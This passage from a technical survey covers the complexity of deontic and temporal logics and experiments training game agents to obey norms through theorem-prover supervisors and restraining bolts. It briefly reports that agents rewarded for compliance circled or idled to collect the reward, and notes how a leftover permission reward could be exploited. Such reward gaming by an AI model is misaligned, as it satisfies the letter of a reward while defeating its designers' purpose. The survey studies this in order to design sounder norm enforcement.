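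*Generalized Modal Satisfiability* (2008) reports Joseph Halpern's result that a fixed limit on the nesting of modal operators makes satisfiability NP-complete for the modal logic K, which is SDL without the axiom Op → ¬O¬p. The argument about the number of worlds gives the same result for SDL. In S4 the problem stays PSPACE-complete, because a single necessity operator applies to worlds any number of steps away, without nesting. Norms in practice rarely nest duties and permissions deeply. "The hospital is required to allow visitors" has one permission inside a duty, and it is hard to think of a rule with four levels.

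Hemaspaandra's main result is that satisfiability for SDL's models is in P, even with unlimited nesting, if the norms contain no "or" and negation applies only to atomic statements. This is because such a set of norms is consistent whenever every two of its members are. The eight-world formula above is therefore easy to decide. Pairwise consistency is not enough once norms contain "or". For example, if a robot must carry medicine, must carry a sample, and must leave at least one of them behind, it can fulfil any two of these duties but not all three.

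Conditional norms contain an implicit "or", because sample → O lab means ¬sample ∨ O lab. Once the designer fixes all the facts in a situation, each simple conditional norm either no longer applies or reduces to its consequence. If those consequences contain no "or", checking the norms for one situation takes little computation, and most of the computation goes into searching for a situation in which they conflict.

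Without "or", the same problem is coNP-complete for K. Adding the axiom Op → ¬O¬p makes it easier, although philosophers often object that the axiom rules out dilemmas. In K, Op, O¬p and Pq are inconsistent together, but any two of them are consistent, because K allows a world with no ideal worlds, where Op and O¬p are both true.

LTL does not become comparably easier to decide when the vocabulary is small. *On complexity of propositional Linear-time Temporal Logic with finitely many variables* (2017) proves that satisfiability and model checking remain PSPACE-hard when formulas contain only one atomic statement. A formula can use that statement's truth values at successive steps of a run to encode information that would otherwise require many statements.

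### One run or a whole tree

A program can reduce LTL satisfiability to model checking, which helps explain why the two have the same complexity. It takes a system in which every run is possible and checks ¬φ, so any counterexample is a run on which φ is true. For k atomic statements this system has 2ᵏ states, but the program doesn't need to store them all, because it can construct the run one state at a time and store only which parts of φ still have to come true.

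Model checking for CTL* reduces to model checking for LTL. To check AG(call → EX ward), a program first finds the states where EX ward is true and labels them with a new atomic statement, *option*. In the hospital robot's system, only the state Called gets this label. The program then checks the LTL formula G(call → option). If a formula has more quantifiers, the program works from the innermost outwards, solving an LTL problem for each one. The number of these problems is at most the length of the formula, so polynomial memory is still enough.

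This relies on a system whose states the program can label. A satisfiability question doesn't come with one, so the program has to find out whether any suitable tree exists. For LTL a single run is enough, and as the program follows it, it can guess which parts of the formula will come true later. In a tree, several futures start from the same state, so a guess may be right for one branch and wrong for another. The program has to keep track of all the guesses that are still possible. A formula of length n has up to about 2ⁿ combinations of parts that could be true, and there are about 2^(2ⁿ) sets of such combinations. In CTL only one temporal operator follows each quantifier, which keeps the growth to a single exponential.

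The same problem arises in LTL synthesis, although LTL has no path quantifiers. A robot has to act before it knows what the nurses will do next. Its strategy is therefore a tree with a branch for each thing they might do, and the formula has to be true on every branch.

### Thirty variables, a billion states

*A traditional tree-style tableau for LTL* (2016) cites a model-checking algorithm whose running time is exponential in the length of the formula but only linear in the size of the system. Ignoring constant factors, the bound is

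number of states × 2^(length of formula)

The robot's system has 5 states, and its duty G(sample → F lab) has 5 symbols, not counting brackets, so the bound is 5 × 2⁵ = 160 steps. Ten duties of this length joined by "and" would form a formula with 59 symbols, and the bound would be 5 × 2⁵⁹, or about 2.9 billion billion steps. At a billion steps per second, that would take about 91 years. But a system satisfies the long formula exactly when it satisfies each duty, so the designer can check the duties separately in at most 10 × 160 = 1,600 steps.

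This shortcut doesn't work for consistency or synthesis. Ten duties can conflict even if each is satisfiable alone, and a strategy that fulfils one duty may violate another.

For CTL, the bound is the number of states multiplied by the length of the formula. AG(sample → EF lab) has 7 symbols, counting A and E, so checking it on the robot's 5 states takes about 35 steps.

Real systems have far more than 5 states. Suppose a hospital has ten rooms, and the robot's behaviour depends on whether each room's door is open, whether someone is inside and whether disinfection is in progress. These 30 yes-or-no variables have 2³⁰ = 1,073,741,824 combinations, each a possible state. With the same five-symbol duty, the bound becomes 34 billion steps, or 34 seconds at a billion steps per second. At that speed, the bound would be almost ten hours with 40 variables and about 1,170 years with 60.

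*Some approximations in Model Checking and Testing* (2013) calls this growth "state explosion" and notes that the size of the system usually matters more than the size of the formula, since most specifications are short. State explosion affects CTL too. The result that CTL model checking is in P assumes that the input lists every state. Engineers usually start from a program with variables, and an algorithm that goes through every state takes time exponential in the number of variables.

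Model checkers use several methods to avoid listing every state. Some generate a state only when the search reaches it. Others represent large sets of states with compact decision diagrams, or use a propositional satisfiability solver to search for a counterexample. These methods often work well, but none removes the worst case.

### Checking a company's procedures

Proving that a company's procedures comply with regulations is a restricted form of model checking. In *Proving Regulatory Compliance*, Colombo Tosatto, Governatori and van Beest (2021) study procedures made of properly nested blocks, without loops. Tasks run in sequence, in parallel or as alternatives, and each task makes certain atomic statements true or false. An obligation is either a maintenance or an achievement obligation, and is in force either throughout or only from a trigger to a deadline.

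The cost depends on whether the obligations contain only literals, which are atomic statements and their negations, or compound formulas. It also depends on whether the company asks if every way of carrying out the procedure complies, or only if some way does:

| Obligations | Does every execution comply? | Does some execution comply? |
|---|---|---|
| One, always in force, literals only | P | P |
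| One, conditional, literals only | P | open |
| Several, literals only | P | NP-complete |
| One or several, with compound formulas | coNP-complete | NP-complete |

In the middle column, several obligations are no harder than one, because the company can check each separately. In the right-hand column, separate checks aren't enough, because the company needs a single execution that satisfies all the obligations. Similarly, ten duties of a robot can be checked one at a time, but testing whether they are consistent means considering them together.

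The new result in the 2021 paper is that even one unconditional obligation is coNP-complete if it contains a compound formula. The proof uses the problem of whether a propositional formula φ is a tautology, which is coNP-complete:

1. For each atomic statement in φ, create a choice between a task that makes it true and a task that makes it false.
2. Put these choices in sequence, after an initial task that makes all the statements true.
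3. Impose a single obligation to keep φ true throughout.

The executions cover every combination of truth values, so they all comply exactly when φ is a tautology. A procedure with 30 such choices fits on a page or two but has about a billion executions.

In *Business Process Full Compliance with Respect to a Set of Conditional Obligation*, Colombo Tosatto, Governatori and Van Beest (2020) give a faster method for literals. They represent the procedure as a tree of blocks and look for possible violations from the smallest blocks upwards. This takes polynomial time even with many conditional obligations.

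The 2021 paper also claims to have classified every variant of the question of whether *no* execution complies. But this question always has the opposite answer to the one in the right-hand column, so the case that is open there should be open here too.

### Logics made for norms

The logics that researchers designed for norms vary more widely in cost than the general-purpose ones:

| Logic | Question | Cost |
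|---|---|---|
| Dyadic deontic logic with one ranking for all worlds | satisfiability | NP-complete |
| Defeasible deontic logic | which conclusions follow | linear time |
| Normative Temporal Logic | model checking | from P-complete to EXPTIME-hard |
| STIT for individuals, one agent | satisfiability | NP-complete |
| STIT for individuals, several agents | satisfiability | NEXPTIME-complete |
| STIT for groups, three or more agents | satisfiability | undecidable |
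| Temporal STIT | satisfiability | 2EXPTIME-complete |

Satisfiability can be easier to decide in dyadic deontic logic than in SDL, although the dyadic logic's conditional operator is more expressive. Nir Friedman and Joseph Halpern showed in 1994 that satisfiability for logics of this general kind is usually PSPACE-complete, but NP-complete if all worlds share one ranking. In that case O(p|q) has the same truth value at every world, so nesting one duty inside another doesn't require new worlds. If each world has its own ranking but the same set of possible worlds, the problem becomes EXPTIME-complete, even with little nesting.

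Reasoning in defeasible deontic logic (DDL) takes little computation because the language is limited. Its rules connect literals, so a program never has to try out alternatives or search for possible worlds. It goes through the rules repeatedly, deleting each condition that it has established and each rule that it has refuted. Michael Maher proved in 2001 that this takes linear time for basic defeasible logic, and Governatori and his co-authors later extended the result to a version with obligations and strong permissions. DDL derives the norms in force in one situation, so it can't replace model checking, which examines all the runs of a system.

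Normative Temporal Logic (NTL) treats norms as forbidden transitions, and how hard its questions are to decide depends on what the designer supplies. If the designer lists the states and the forbidden transitions, an algorithm can delete those transitions wherever a formula refers to the norms and then proceed as for CTL. This problem is P-complete. If the designer instead describes the system with a compact program and leaves the norms open, the question becomes whether any suitable norms exist, which Ågotnes and his co-authors show is EXPTIME-hard to decide.

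Galimullin and colleagues found a similar gap in their logic of granted and revoked actions, where it is easier to evaluate a proposed change, such as a new rule for robots, than to find one that works. Checking the effect of a given change is P-complete. It takes polynomial time because a program can update the system and apply the usual algorithm. Deciding whether some change of at most a given size would achieve a goal is NP-complete. The problem is in NP because the change itself serves as a short proof of a "yes" answer. They prove hardness by translating propositional satisfiability problems into systems where choosing which actions to grant amounts to choosing truth values.

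Satisfiability in STIT logic is hard to decide because agents choose independently. If three agents have ten options each, all 1,000 combinations must be possible, so a model has to contain them all. Philippe Balbiani, Andreas Herzig and Nicolas Troquard showed in 2008 that the problem is NP-complete for one agent and NEXPTIME-complete for several. NEXPTIME is defined like NP, except that the proofs can be exponentially long.

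Herzig and François Schwarzentruber proved that the logic becomes undecidable when it includes groups. The combinations of the agents' choices form a grid. With three agents, fixing the choices of two leaves a line of cells, one for each option of the third. A formula about a pair of agents can describe what holds along such a line, and different pairs give lines in different directions. With three directions, formulas can simulate any computer program.

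Adding time to STIT makes questions harder to decide, but less so than adding groups. *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems* cites Joseph Boudou and Emiliano Lorini's proof that temporal STIT is 2EXPTIME-complete, which puts it in the same complexity class as CTL*. The paper's own logic is also decidable, and it has an operator for the group of all agents but none for smaller groups.

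### Putting duties and time together

SDL and LTL are both PSPACE-complete, but the complexity of a logic that combines them depends on how closely it connects duties with time.

In the loosest combination of deontic and temporal logic, the duties at one moment have no logical connection with those at the next. In the 1980s, Halpern and Vardi studied such combinations with knowledge in place of obligation. They found that deciding questions in a combined logic of knowledge and linear time is still PSPACE-complete when no principles connect the two. With connecting principles, the problem becomes harder, and some of their logics are undecidable.

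The tightest combination is a product, where time runs in one direction and possible worlds in the other. This is the structure we get by comparing each moment of the actual run with the same moment of the ideal runs. It makes both of these principles valid:

- XOp → OXp ("no learning")
- OXp → XOp

Together, these conditions mean that the order doesn't matter when one moves forward in time and to an ideal world. The model is therefore shaped like a grid. A formula can describe a computer's memory along one direction and its successive steps along the other, so hard computational problems can be encoded as satisfiability problems. The product of K with itself is decidable but non-elementary, as Stefan Göller, Jean Christoph Jung and Markus Lohrey proved. The product of LTL with itself is undecidable.

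Besides letting a robot escape its duty by waiting, connections such as "no learning" can therefore make a logic of norms much more expensive.

RoCTL* avoids both principles. McCabe-Dansted, French and colleagues (2013), in *Specifying Robustness*, extend CTL* with two operators. Oφ means that φ is true on every path from the current state with no failure after the present moment. With the violation marker V, this is

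A(XG¬V → φ)

Unlike A(G¬V → φ), this definition ignores a current violation, so an agent that has just broken a norm still has sensible duties. The logic also requires every state to have at least one failure-free path.

The two principles fail, for example, for a robot that should pass an obstacle on the right but, if it has started to pass on the left, should continue on the left. Before it moves, OXG right is true. If it starts to pass on the left anyway, then at the next moment G left is obligatory and G right no longer is. So OXp is true and XOp is false when p is G right, and the reverse holds when p is G left.

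The other new operator is "robustly", written ▲. The formula ▲φ is true when φ holds on the current path and on every path that leaves it at some point with at most one new failure. McCabe-Dansted and colleagues use it for a variant of Chisholm's example:

- OF help
- O▲(¬F help ↔ F warn)

You must help your neighbour eventually, and you must warn him if and only if you won't help. Without ▲, the duty to warn someone you don't help would be redundant, as it was in SDL. The operator extends the duty to paths with one failure, including some where you don't help. The drawback is that this formula no longer requires a warning if help fails to arrive only after two failures.

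Such a count suits engineering problems better. In another example, a cat never eats two hours in a row, and its owner may forget to fill the bowl once. One can derive from these rules that if the owner always has a duty to have the bowl full by the next hour, the cat finds food at every feeding time even after one failure.

McCabe-Dansted and colleagues prove that every RoCTL* formula is equivalent to some CTL* formula, so the new operators add no expressive power. The obligation operator is easy to translate using the definition with V, but each level of nesting of ▲ can make the CTL* formula exponentially longer. They prove that no translation can avoid this growth, so RoCTL* is non-elementarily more succinct than CTL*.

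The proof uses a family of trees arranged in levels. Each tree at the lowest level is a single node labelled with truth values for a few atomic statements. Each tree at a higher level has half of the trees from the level directly below as its branches. With two atomic statements, the first five levels contain 4, 6, 20, 184,756 and more than 2^92,378 different trees.

A RoCTL* formula can test whether two such trees, encoded one after the other in a transition system, are the same, and its length grows in proportion to the height of the trees and the number of statements. An automaton for the same test needs enough states to distinguish every possible first tree. Converting a CTL* formula into an automaton increases its size by at most a fixed number of exponentials, so an equivalent CTL* formula must be enormously long.

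RoCTL* is decidable, but McCabe-Dansted and colleagues knew of no elementary upper bound for its satisfiability problem. They showed that no procedure that first translates the whole formula into CTL* can be elementary, but their result leaves open whether another kind of procedure could be.

They also point out that useful formulas are usually much easier. Expressing "even with n further failures" takes a chain of n ▲ operators, but the order of complexity is no higher than for a single ▲. If the formulas inside ▲ have limited length, the translation into CTL* is linear. Satisfiability then takes at most doubly exponential time, and model checking takes time exponential in the formula and linear in the system. An even simpler fragment can be model-checked in polynomial time. However, they translated their examples by hand and had not implemented a model checker, so their expectation that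 it would be practical was untested.

### Worst cases and ordinary norms

A complexity class describes how hard the worst inputs are but not how often they occur. The formulas used to prove that LTL model checking is PSPACE-hard describe a computer's workings step by step. Many prohibitions are much simpler, with the form G(q → p), where p and q contain no temporal operators. A program can check such a formula by visiting every reachable state once.

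Synthesis also has easy cases. In 2006, Nir Piterman, Amir Pnueli and Yaniv Sa'ar described a method for formulas that combine simple assumptions about the environment with simple requirements on the system. A hospital might assume that the laboratory door is open again and again, and require the robot to deliver again and again. For formulas of this form, synthesis takes time proportional to the cube of the number of states instead of doubly exponential time. But 30 variables can produce a billion states, and the cube of a billion is still a very large number of steps.

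Finding a robot's best action is a separate problem. For a Markov decision process (MDP) with a list of states, a program can find the policy with the highest expected reward in polynomial time. The problem can be much harder if the robot must also satisfy an LTL formula. Costas Courcoubetis and Mihalis Yannakakis proved in 1995 that deciding whether some policy satisfies a formula with probability 1 is 2EXPTIME-complete, although for any fixed formula the time is polynomial in the size of the MDP. The worst-case time therefore grows more slowly when a hospital adds rooms to its building than when it adds norms to its rule book.

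## What working systems show

Researchers have built agents that use LTL or defeasible deontic logic (DDL) to help choose their actions. Most only play small games, but the games include exceptions, conflicts, deadlines and contrary-to-duty obligations, so they test whether a logic's treatment of these norms still works when an agent has to act on it.

### Suspending a norm at a price

The vacuum-cleaning robot of Kasenberg and Scheutz follows LTL norms in a Markov decision process (MDP) whose probabilities it already knows. There is a standard method for finding the policy most likely to satisfy an LTL formula in such an MDP:

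1. Translate the formula into an automaton, which reads the atomic statements true at each step and changes its own state to keep track of what the formula still requires.
2. Pair every state of the MDP with every state of the automaton.
3. Find the groups of paired states in which the robot can stay forever and satisfy the formula.
4. Compute the policy with the highest probability of reaching one of these groups.

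The robot shares a building with a person who wanders between rooms and sometimes makes a mess. Some messes damage the robot, and some injure anyone who walks into them without a warning. The robot has four norms, each with a weight:

| Norm | Weight |
|---|---|
| Keep all rooms clean | 1 |
| Don't talk to people while they are speaking | 5 |
| Don't get damaged | 200 |
| Don't injure people or let them be injured | 40,000 |

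Here the standard method can't distinguish a diligent robot from one that never leaves its dock. The person eventually makes a mess, which makes "all rooms are always clean" false, so every policy has probability zero of satisfying all four norms.

Kasenberg and Scheutz let the robot suspend any norm for one step at a time. The automaton for that norm then stays in its current state, as if the step had not happened, and the robot's total penalty grows by the norm's weight. If a norm of weight 1 requires a clean room and the room is dirty for three steps, the penalty is 3, and afterwards the norm applies again. The total distinguishes one violation from fifty, which a single LTL formula cannot do.

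Suppose someone in the middle of a conversation is about to walk into a harmful mess. The robot's penalty is 5 per step for interrupting and at least 40,000 for allowing the injury, so it should interrupt. The weights lead it to act as it would under an exception for emergencies, but the interruption still counts as a violation, whereas a permission would make it blameless.

Weights can also have consequences that are hard to foresee. The method discounts future penalties, so at a rate of 1% per step, leaving the rooms dirty forever carries a total penalty of at most 100, half the penalty for suspending the norm against damage for a single step now.

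Neufeld and colleagues point out that this work doesn't discuss permissions or contrary-to-duty obligations. It could probably handle simple contrary-to-duty cases. If staying out of the isolation ward and wearing a cover inside had separate weights, a robot in the ward would be penalized for one violation with its cover on and for two without it. A more serious limitation is that the robot needs a complete model of its environment before it can plan.

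### A theorem prover that vetoes actions

Many agents have no such model and learn by trial and error which actions earn rewards. In 2021, Emery Neufeld, Ezio Bartocci, Agata Ciabattoni and Guido Governatori introduced a "normative supervisor" for agents of this kind. Neufeld (2024), in *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving*, describes what it does at each step:

1. It translates the labels of the current state (the atomic statements true there) into facts.
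2. A theorem prover for DDL combines the facts with the norms and derives what is obligatory and what is forbidden.
3. The supervisor removes the forbidden actions from the agent's options.
4. If no action is left, it allows those that conflict with the fewest applicable norms.
5. The agent takes the remaining action that it expects to earn the most.

In Pac-Man with a ban on eating ghosts, the supervised agents ate an average of 0.02 and 0.04 ghosts per game (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, 2026). An earlier agent that inferred the norm from examples of play ate 0.03. The supervised agents violated the norm only in positions where every available move broke it.

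One of the supervisor's two drawbacks is the overhead of running the prover at every step. A single run takes little time, but training can require millions of steps.

The other is lack of foresight. A self-driving car with a supervisor plans its route without considering the norms. When the car reaches a private road, the supervisor makes it turn round. If the street leading there is one-way, the car has to either trespass or reverse illegally, although a different route would have avoided both violations. In a small Pac-Man maze, the supervisor greatly reduced the agent's score and the number of games it won, because it stopped the agent from following the strategy it had learned.

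### Testing every set of labels

Both drawbacks would disappear if the legal reasoning took place before training and produced an LTL formula, since methods for training agents to satisfy LTL formulas already existed. In 2022, Neufeld and colleagues published an algorithm for this:

1. List every set of labels that a state could have.
2. For each set, ask the DDL prover which obligations are in force and whether the state fulfils them.
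3. If the state fails to fulfil one, add its set of labels to a list of bad states.
4. Write an LTL formula that is true of a run when none of the bad states ever occurs.

If the hospital robot has only the labels *ward* and *call*, there are four sets of labels, and the only bad one is *ward* without *call*. The formula should therefore be G¬(ward ∧ ¬call), which is equivalent to G(ward → call).

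The paper's formula, however, would include only the labels that are present in a bad state, not those that are absent. For the hospital robot this gives G¬ward, which also rules out the permitted entry when a nurse calls. The proof that the algorithm is correct seems to miss such cases. The formula can be fixed simply by including the absent labels, as in G¬(ward ∧ ¬call).

The amount of computation is harder to reduce. Each additional label doubles the number of sets, so 20 labels require 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 calls to the prover. The game that Neufeld and colleagues used as a test has 29 labels, which would require more than 500 million calls. A program can leave out labels that are irrelevant to the norms, and it has to run the algorithm only once.

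State labels also don't record actions. If a driver must stop at a red light, the label *red* doesn't determine whether the driver stops. A second algorithm therefore describes each action by the labels before and after it and repeats the test for every action in every set of labels.

### The merchant in the forest

In the test game, a merchant crosses a forest to reach a market. It earns rewards for collecting wood and ore on the way and for delivering them. Bandits attack in some areas, and the merchant can fight them, try to escape or negotiate by unloading its goods. Without norms, its best strategy is to take the route with the most resources and fight the bandits.

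The first set of norms requires the merchant to be environmentally friendly. Picking up wood counts as deforestation, which is forbidden, but a merchant who has no wood yet may pick some up. The algorithm turned these norms into

G((at-wood ∧ has-wood) → ¬(at-wood ∧ X collected))

where *collected* is true just after the merchant has picked something up. The best route that satisfies this formula was the same as the supervised agent's route.

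A second version added that cutting down a tree also counts as deforestation, and that anyone permitted to pick up wood may also cut it. One permission depends on another, as in Governatori's Privacy Act example. The routes matched again, but the formula was too strict. It described cutting as being at a tree and, one step later, at a piece of wood, so a merchant who already had wood would violate it by walking from a tree to a neighbouring cell where wood happened to lie.

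The algorithm failed with the "pacifist" norms:

- The merchant must not enter a dangerous area.
- If it is in one, it must negotiate.

For these, the algorithm produced a formula equivalent to G¬danger. Every way to the market leads through at least one dangerous area, so a merchant obeying this formula could never leave the region around its home. When Neufeld and colleagues removed the first norm, the formula required only that the merchant unload its goods in dangerous areas. The best route then went through two such areas, although the merchant could have avoided the second. The supervised agent fulfilled the norms' purpose by unloading in the first area, which it could not avoid, and staying out of the second.

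They also proved that this holds beyond the game. Full compliance makes a contrary-to-duty obligation redundant, as with the rule about the hospital robot's protective cover. If a formula accepts compensated violations, the original duty usually makes no difference to it.

This experiment compares LTL and DDL on the same task. The software for training agents under LTL formulas wasn't ready, so Neufeld and colleagues chose the best LTL routes by hand. The comparison therefore shows which behaviour the formulas allow, not how well an agent would learn it.

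### Punishing a learner for violations

The supervised agent can also gain foresight by learning from the prover's verdicts. In norm-guided learning, the agent gets a punishment of 1 for every step at which it violates a norm. It chooses the action with the lowest expected total punishment, breaking ties in favour of the highest expected reward.

Neufeld tried this on the pacifist merchant. The agent avoided the second dangerous area but fought the bandits in the first. Being in that area was already a violation, so the agent received the same punishment whether it fought or unloaded, and fighting was more profitable.

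To correct this, Neufeld added a count of the norms that each action breaks. In the first area, fighting breaks two norms and unloading breaks one, so the agent now unloaded. On another map, avoiding the second dangerous area meant crossing two others later, so the agent chose to enter it because this led to fewer violations overall.

However, the agent first minimises the number of *steps* with a violation and uses the count only to break ties. It would prefer one step that broke ten norms to two steps that broke one norm each, if the steps were all equally close in time. The learned values must also tie exactly for the count to matter, which may be rare when actions have random results.

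Neufeld also changed the test for violations. The original supervisor excluded an action only if it could derive that the action itself was forbidden. If unloading and singing both counted as negotiating, the duty to negotiate became a duty to unload and a duty to sing, and each ruled out the other because the merchant can do only one thing at a time. The new test finds a violation when the prover can derive that something is obligatory but cannot derive that it is the case, so either unloading or singing is enough to fulfil the duty to negotiate.

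A solution similar to the LTL algorithm reduces the overhead. Before training, a program tests each action with all the relevant sets of labels and stores the number of violations in a table. For the merchant, making the table took 484 milliseconds. Using it cut the time for 3,000 rounds of training from 4,542 to 21 milliseconds, a saving of 99.5%, or about 89% if we include the time to make the table. For 500 rounds, the saving including that time is only about a third.

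The table makes DDL fast enough for training, but it doesn't extend what the logic can express. The supervisor doesn't support temporal obligations, so it can't represent a duty to deliver medicine before noon.

### Why rewarding compliance can backfire

In 2019, Giuseppe De Giacomo and colleagues published a method that does handle time. They called it a restraining bolt, after a device that makes droids obey in *Star Wars*. Each requirement is a formula of LTL for finite runs, and the agent receives a reward whenever the events so far satisfy it. A program turns each formula into an automaton and adds the automaton's state to what the agent can observe. The agent needs no model of its environment, and it can plan for requirements that extend over many steps.

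The method was meant for safety requirements, and Neufeld and colleagues found in 2024 that it works badly for conditional norms. A merchant agent that must not cut down trees satisfies G(tree → ¬cut) at every step when it isn't cutting one. It therefore earns the reward even when it does nothing, and in their experiments agents moved in circles to collect more.

They illustrate this with a small map. Cutting wood or extracting ore earns 50 points, and each item earns another 100 at the market. The merchant can also stay in a dangerous area and make 15 hopeless attempts to escape, after which the game ends with a penalty of 50. The discount factor is 0.9. They calculate that:

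- to make the merchant leave the tree alone, the reward per step must be more than 103.1;
- to make it finish its journey instead of staying with the bandits, the reward must be less than 60.0.

No reward meets both conditions, but the first threshold is based on the merchant losing the reward for only one step after cutting down the tree. Under the ordinary meaning of G, the formula stays false for the rest of the run, so the merchant would lose the reward at every later step too. The first threshold then drops to about 22, and a reward of 40 would work. The example therefore doesn't prove that the original method must fail here, but it does show why rewards for compliance encourage delay, since any reward above 60 makes the merchant stay with the bandits.

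### Punishments instead of rewards

Neufeld and colleagues turned the method round. In a *normative* restraining bolt, each formula describes a violation and carries a punishment:

| Norm | Formula for a violation |
|---|---|
| p is obligatory when q | F(q ∧ ¬p) |
| After q, keep p true until the deadline d | F(q ∧ (¬d U ¬p)) |
| After q, make p true before the deadline d | F(q ∧ (¬p U d)) |

An agent now gains nothing by waiting in a situation where no norm applies. The method builds on Anderson's reduction of obligation to sanctions, but each norm has its own violation marker and penalty.

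For the pacifist merchant, the punishments were 5 for entering a dangerous area and 120 for failing to unload during an attack there. The total punishment was therefore 5 for unloading in the first area and 125 for fighting. After 5,000 rounds of training, the merchant unloaded in the first area and avoided the second. Each formula was an ordinary temporal one, so the earlier failure came from combining both norms in a single formula.

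The bolt also has to reset its automata after each violation. Once the merchant has entered a dangerous area, F danger is true for the rest of the run, so without a reset, entering the second area would add no penalty. The reset returns the automaton to its starting state, so the next violation adds another penalty of 5.

A permission is implemented as a reward that cancels the penalty for breaking a prohibition. Cutting down a tree carries a penalty of 100 points, but a merchant who has no wood yet also receives a reward of 100. The trained agent cut exactly one tree. The reward works as a permission only while the prohibition is in force. If someone removed the prohibition but left the reward in place, the agent would gain 100 points for cutting a tree. In DDL, a permission left over from a repealed prohibition has no such effect.

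The bolts could also handle a deadline. With a punishment of 50 for failing to reach the market by sunset, the merchant took a shorter and less profitable route. The supervisor couldn't have represented this norm. But the bolts have no prover to derive exceptions or work out what counts as deforestation, so the designer has to write the results of that reasoning into the formulas. The designer also had to find suitable punishments by trial and error.

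### From a ranking to exact punishments

The 2025 version finds the punishments automatically. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, ask the designer only to rank the norms. Their algorithm then works in three steps:

1. Compute every policy that is best for some combination of punishments.
2. Among these, keep the policies with the fewest expected violations of the highest norm, then those with the fewest of the second norm, and so on.
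3. Calculate the smallest punishments that make the agent prefer the chosen policy to all others.

An agent that learns the best policy for these punishments provably respects the ranking. Later violations carry less weight in the proof than earlier ones, so postponing a violation also counts as an improvement.

In one test, the merchant's first priority was to reach the market before sunset and its second was to avoid dangerous areas. These norms conflict because the only way to the market leads through a dangerous area. The merchant circled near its home until time ran out when it had only the norm against entering dangerous areas, but with both norms it crossed the first dangerous area and avoided the second. The calculated punishments were 15.5 for missing the sunset deadline and 57.5 for entering a dangerous area. A designer setting these numbers by hand would be unlikely to guess that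 the more important norm would have the smaller punishment.

For the pacifist norms, the algorithm replaced the earlier punishments of 5 and 120 with 2.9 and 67.7. The agent also learned a separate estimate of future violations for each norm, so a designer could switch norms on and off without retraining it. In a test where a permission to cut wood came into force after 15 steps, the merchant left the first tree alone and cut the second. It isn't clear that the guarantee always holds after such changes, because the remaining estimates describe behaviour the agent learned under the old norms.

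The guarantee depends on the first step, which can take a lot of computation. In the worst case, the number of policies to compare is the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states, which is more than 10⁹⁰ for 8 actions and 100 states. Each norm also multiplies the number of states by the size of its automaton. Even with two norms in the merchant's small forest, the calculation took about two and a half hours on a computer with up to 256 gigabytes of memory.

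### Pac-Man with conflicting duties

Larger games have too many states to list their values in a table, so agents estimate the values with neural networks. The 2025 algorithm can't find punishments in this setting. In the 2026 version, Neufeld and colleagues search for them with a program that tries 100 combinations of punishments, trains five agents with each and scores the results.

They also gave up the strict ranking. Under a strict ranking, a self-driving car whose highest norm is to avoid collisions would never drive, because driving always carries a small risk. The new scoring rule gives higher norms more weight but lets a large improvement on a lower norm outweigh a slight loss on a higher one.

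The agents played Pac-Man in a maze with two ghosts. One norm forbade eating ghosts, and a higher one required Pac-Man to eat a ghost before its score reached 100. It could not obey both, so the best it could do was eat exactly one. A contrary-to-duty obligation required it to give up a turn after eating a ghost. These are the results for one of the two learning methods:

| Norms during training | Ghosts eaten per game | Games without the required ghost | Games won | Average score |
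|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.64 | 73% | 85% | 1,498 |
| Eat no ghosts | 0.005 | does not apply | 89% | 839 |
| Eat no ghosts, but eat one early | 1.03 | 4% | 82% | 909 |
| The same, and give up a turn afterwards | 1.10 | 3% | 90% | 1,030 |

In the last row, the agent failed to give up its turn only about three times in 1,000 games. The other learning method did much worse on the conflict, missing the required ghost in 41% of games and winning only 18%. The logic and the norms were the same, so the choice of learning method can greatly affect compliance.

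Agents that learned from images of the screen obeyed the ban on eating ghosts, but training failed for every set of norms that combined the ban with the duty to eat one. The punishment for missing that duty comes long after the moves that caused the failure, which makes the connection hard to learn. The game supplied the labels for the automata, so even the successful agents didn't have to recognise from the image whether a norm was broken. A hospital robot would have to detect that it had entered the isolation ward, and every detection mistake during training would lead to a wrong or missing punishment.

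The new version can therefore handle a much larger game, but it no longer has the guarantee. When Pac-Man also had permission to eat blue ghosts, an alternative set of punishments led to fewer violations of both norms with one of the learning methods. The search also takes a lot of computing time. Training one agent for the hardest norms takes about five hours on one processor core, so training 500 agents takes about 2,500 core-hours.

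Neufeld and colleagues compare their results with those of two methods that describe norms in answer set programming (ASP). Under a ban on eating ghosts, their agents ate 0.005 and 0.009 ghosts per game, compared with 0.06 and 0.19 for the ASP methods. When the ban exempted blue ghosts, the results were about equal, at 0.024 and 0.053 violations compared with 0.03 and 0.05. These figures don't isolate the effect of the logic, because the restraining bolts had more training and the ASP methods used a model of the game.

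### One task, two logics

Six methods have been tried on the pacifist merchant:

| Method | Logic | What the merchant does |
|---|---|---|
| One formula for both norms | LTL | never leaves the region around its home |
| One formula for the duty to negotiate | LTL | enters both dangerous areas |
| Supervisor | DDL | unloads in the first area, avoids the second |
| Same punishment for any violation | DDL | fights in the first area, avoids the second |
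| Punishment with violation counting | DDL | unloads in the first area, avoids the second |
| Separate punishment for each norm | LTL for finite runs | unloads in the first area, avoids the second |

The rules for moving around the forest differed slightly between the experiments, but the successful methods all distinguish an action that breaks one norm from an action that breaks two. The single LTL formulas don't, and neither does the DDL method that gives the same punishment for any violation. Each logic was used in both successful and unsuccessful methods.

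So this task is weak evidence for choosing DDL over LTL. The systems differ more clearly in how much they leave to the designer. The DDL prover works out how the norms interact, whereas restraining bolts leave this reasoning to the designer but let the designer include deadlines. Neither approach uses the path quantifiers of CTL*. The agents compare possible futures through their estimates of reward and punishment, so they don't need a formula to express that a better future is available.

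A system might combine the strengths of the two logics. A DDL prover could list the violating situations for each norm separately, and a restraining bolt could attach a punishment to each list. The designer would then have to write temporal formulas only for norms with deadlines. It is uncertain whether this would work for a real rule book, because none of these agents had to obey more than four duties and prohibitions. With the label-testing algorithm, each additional relevant label would also still double the number of calls to the prover.
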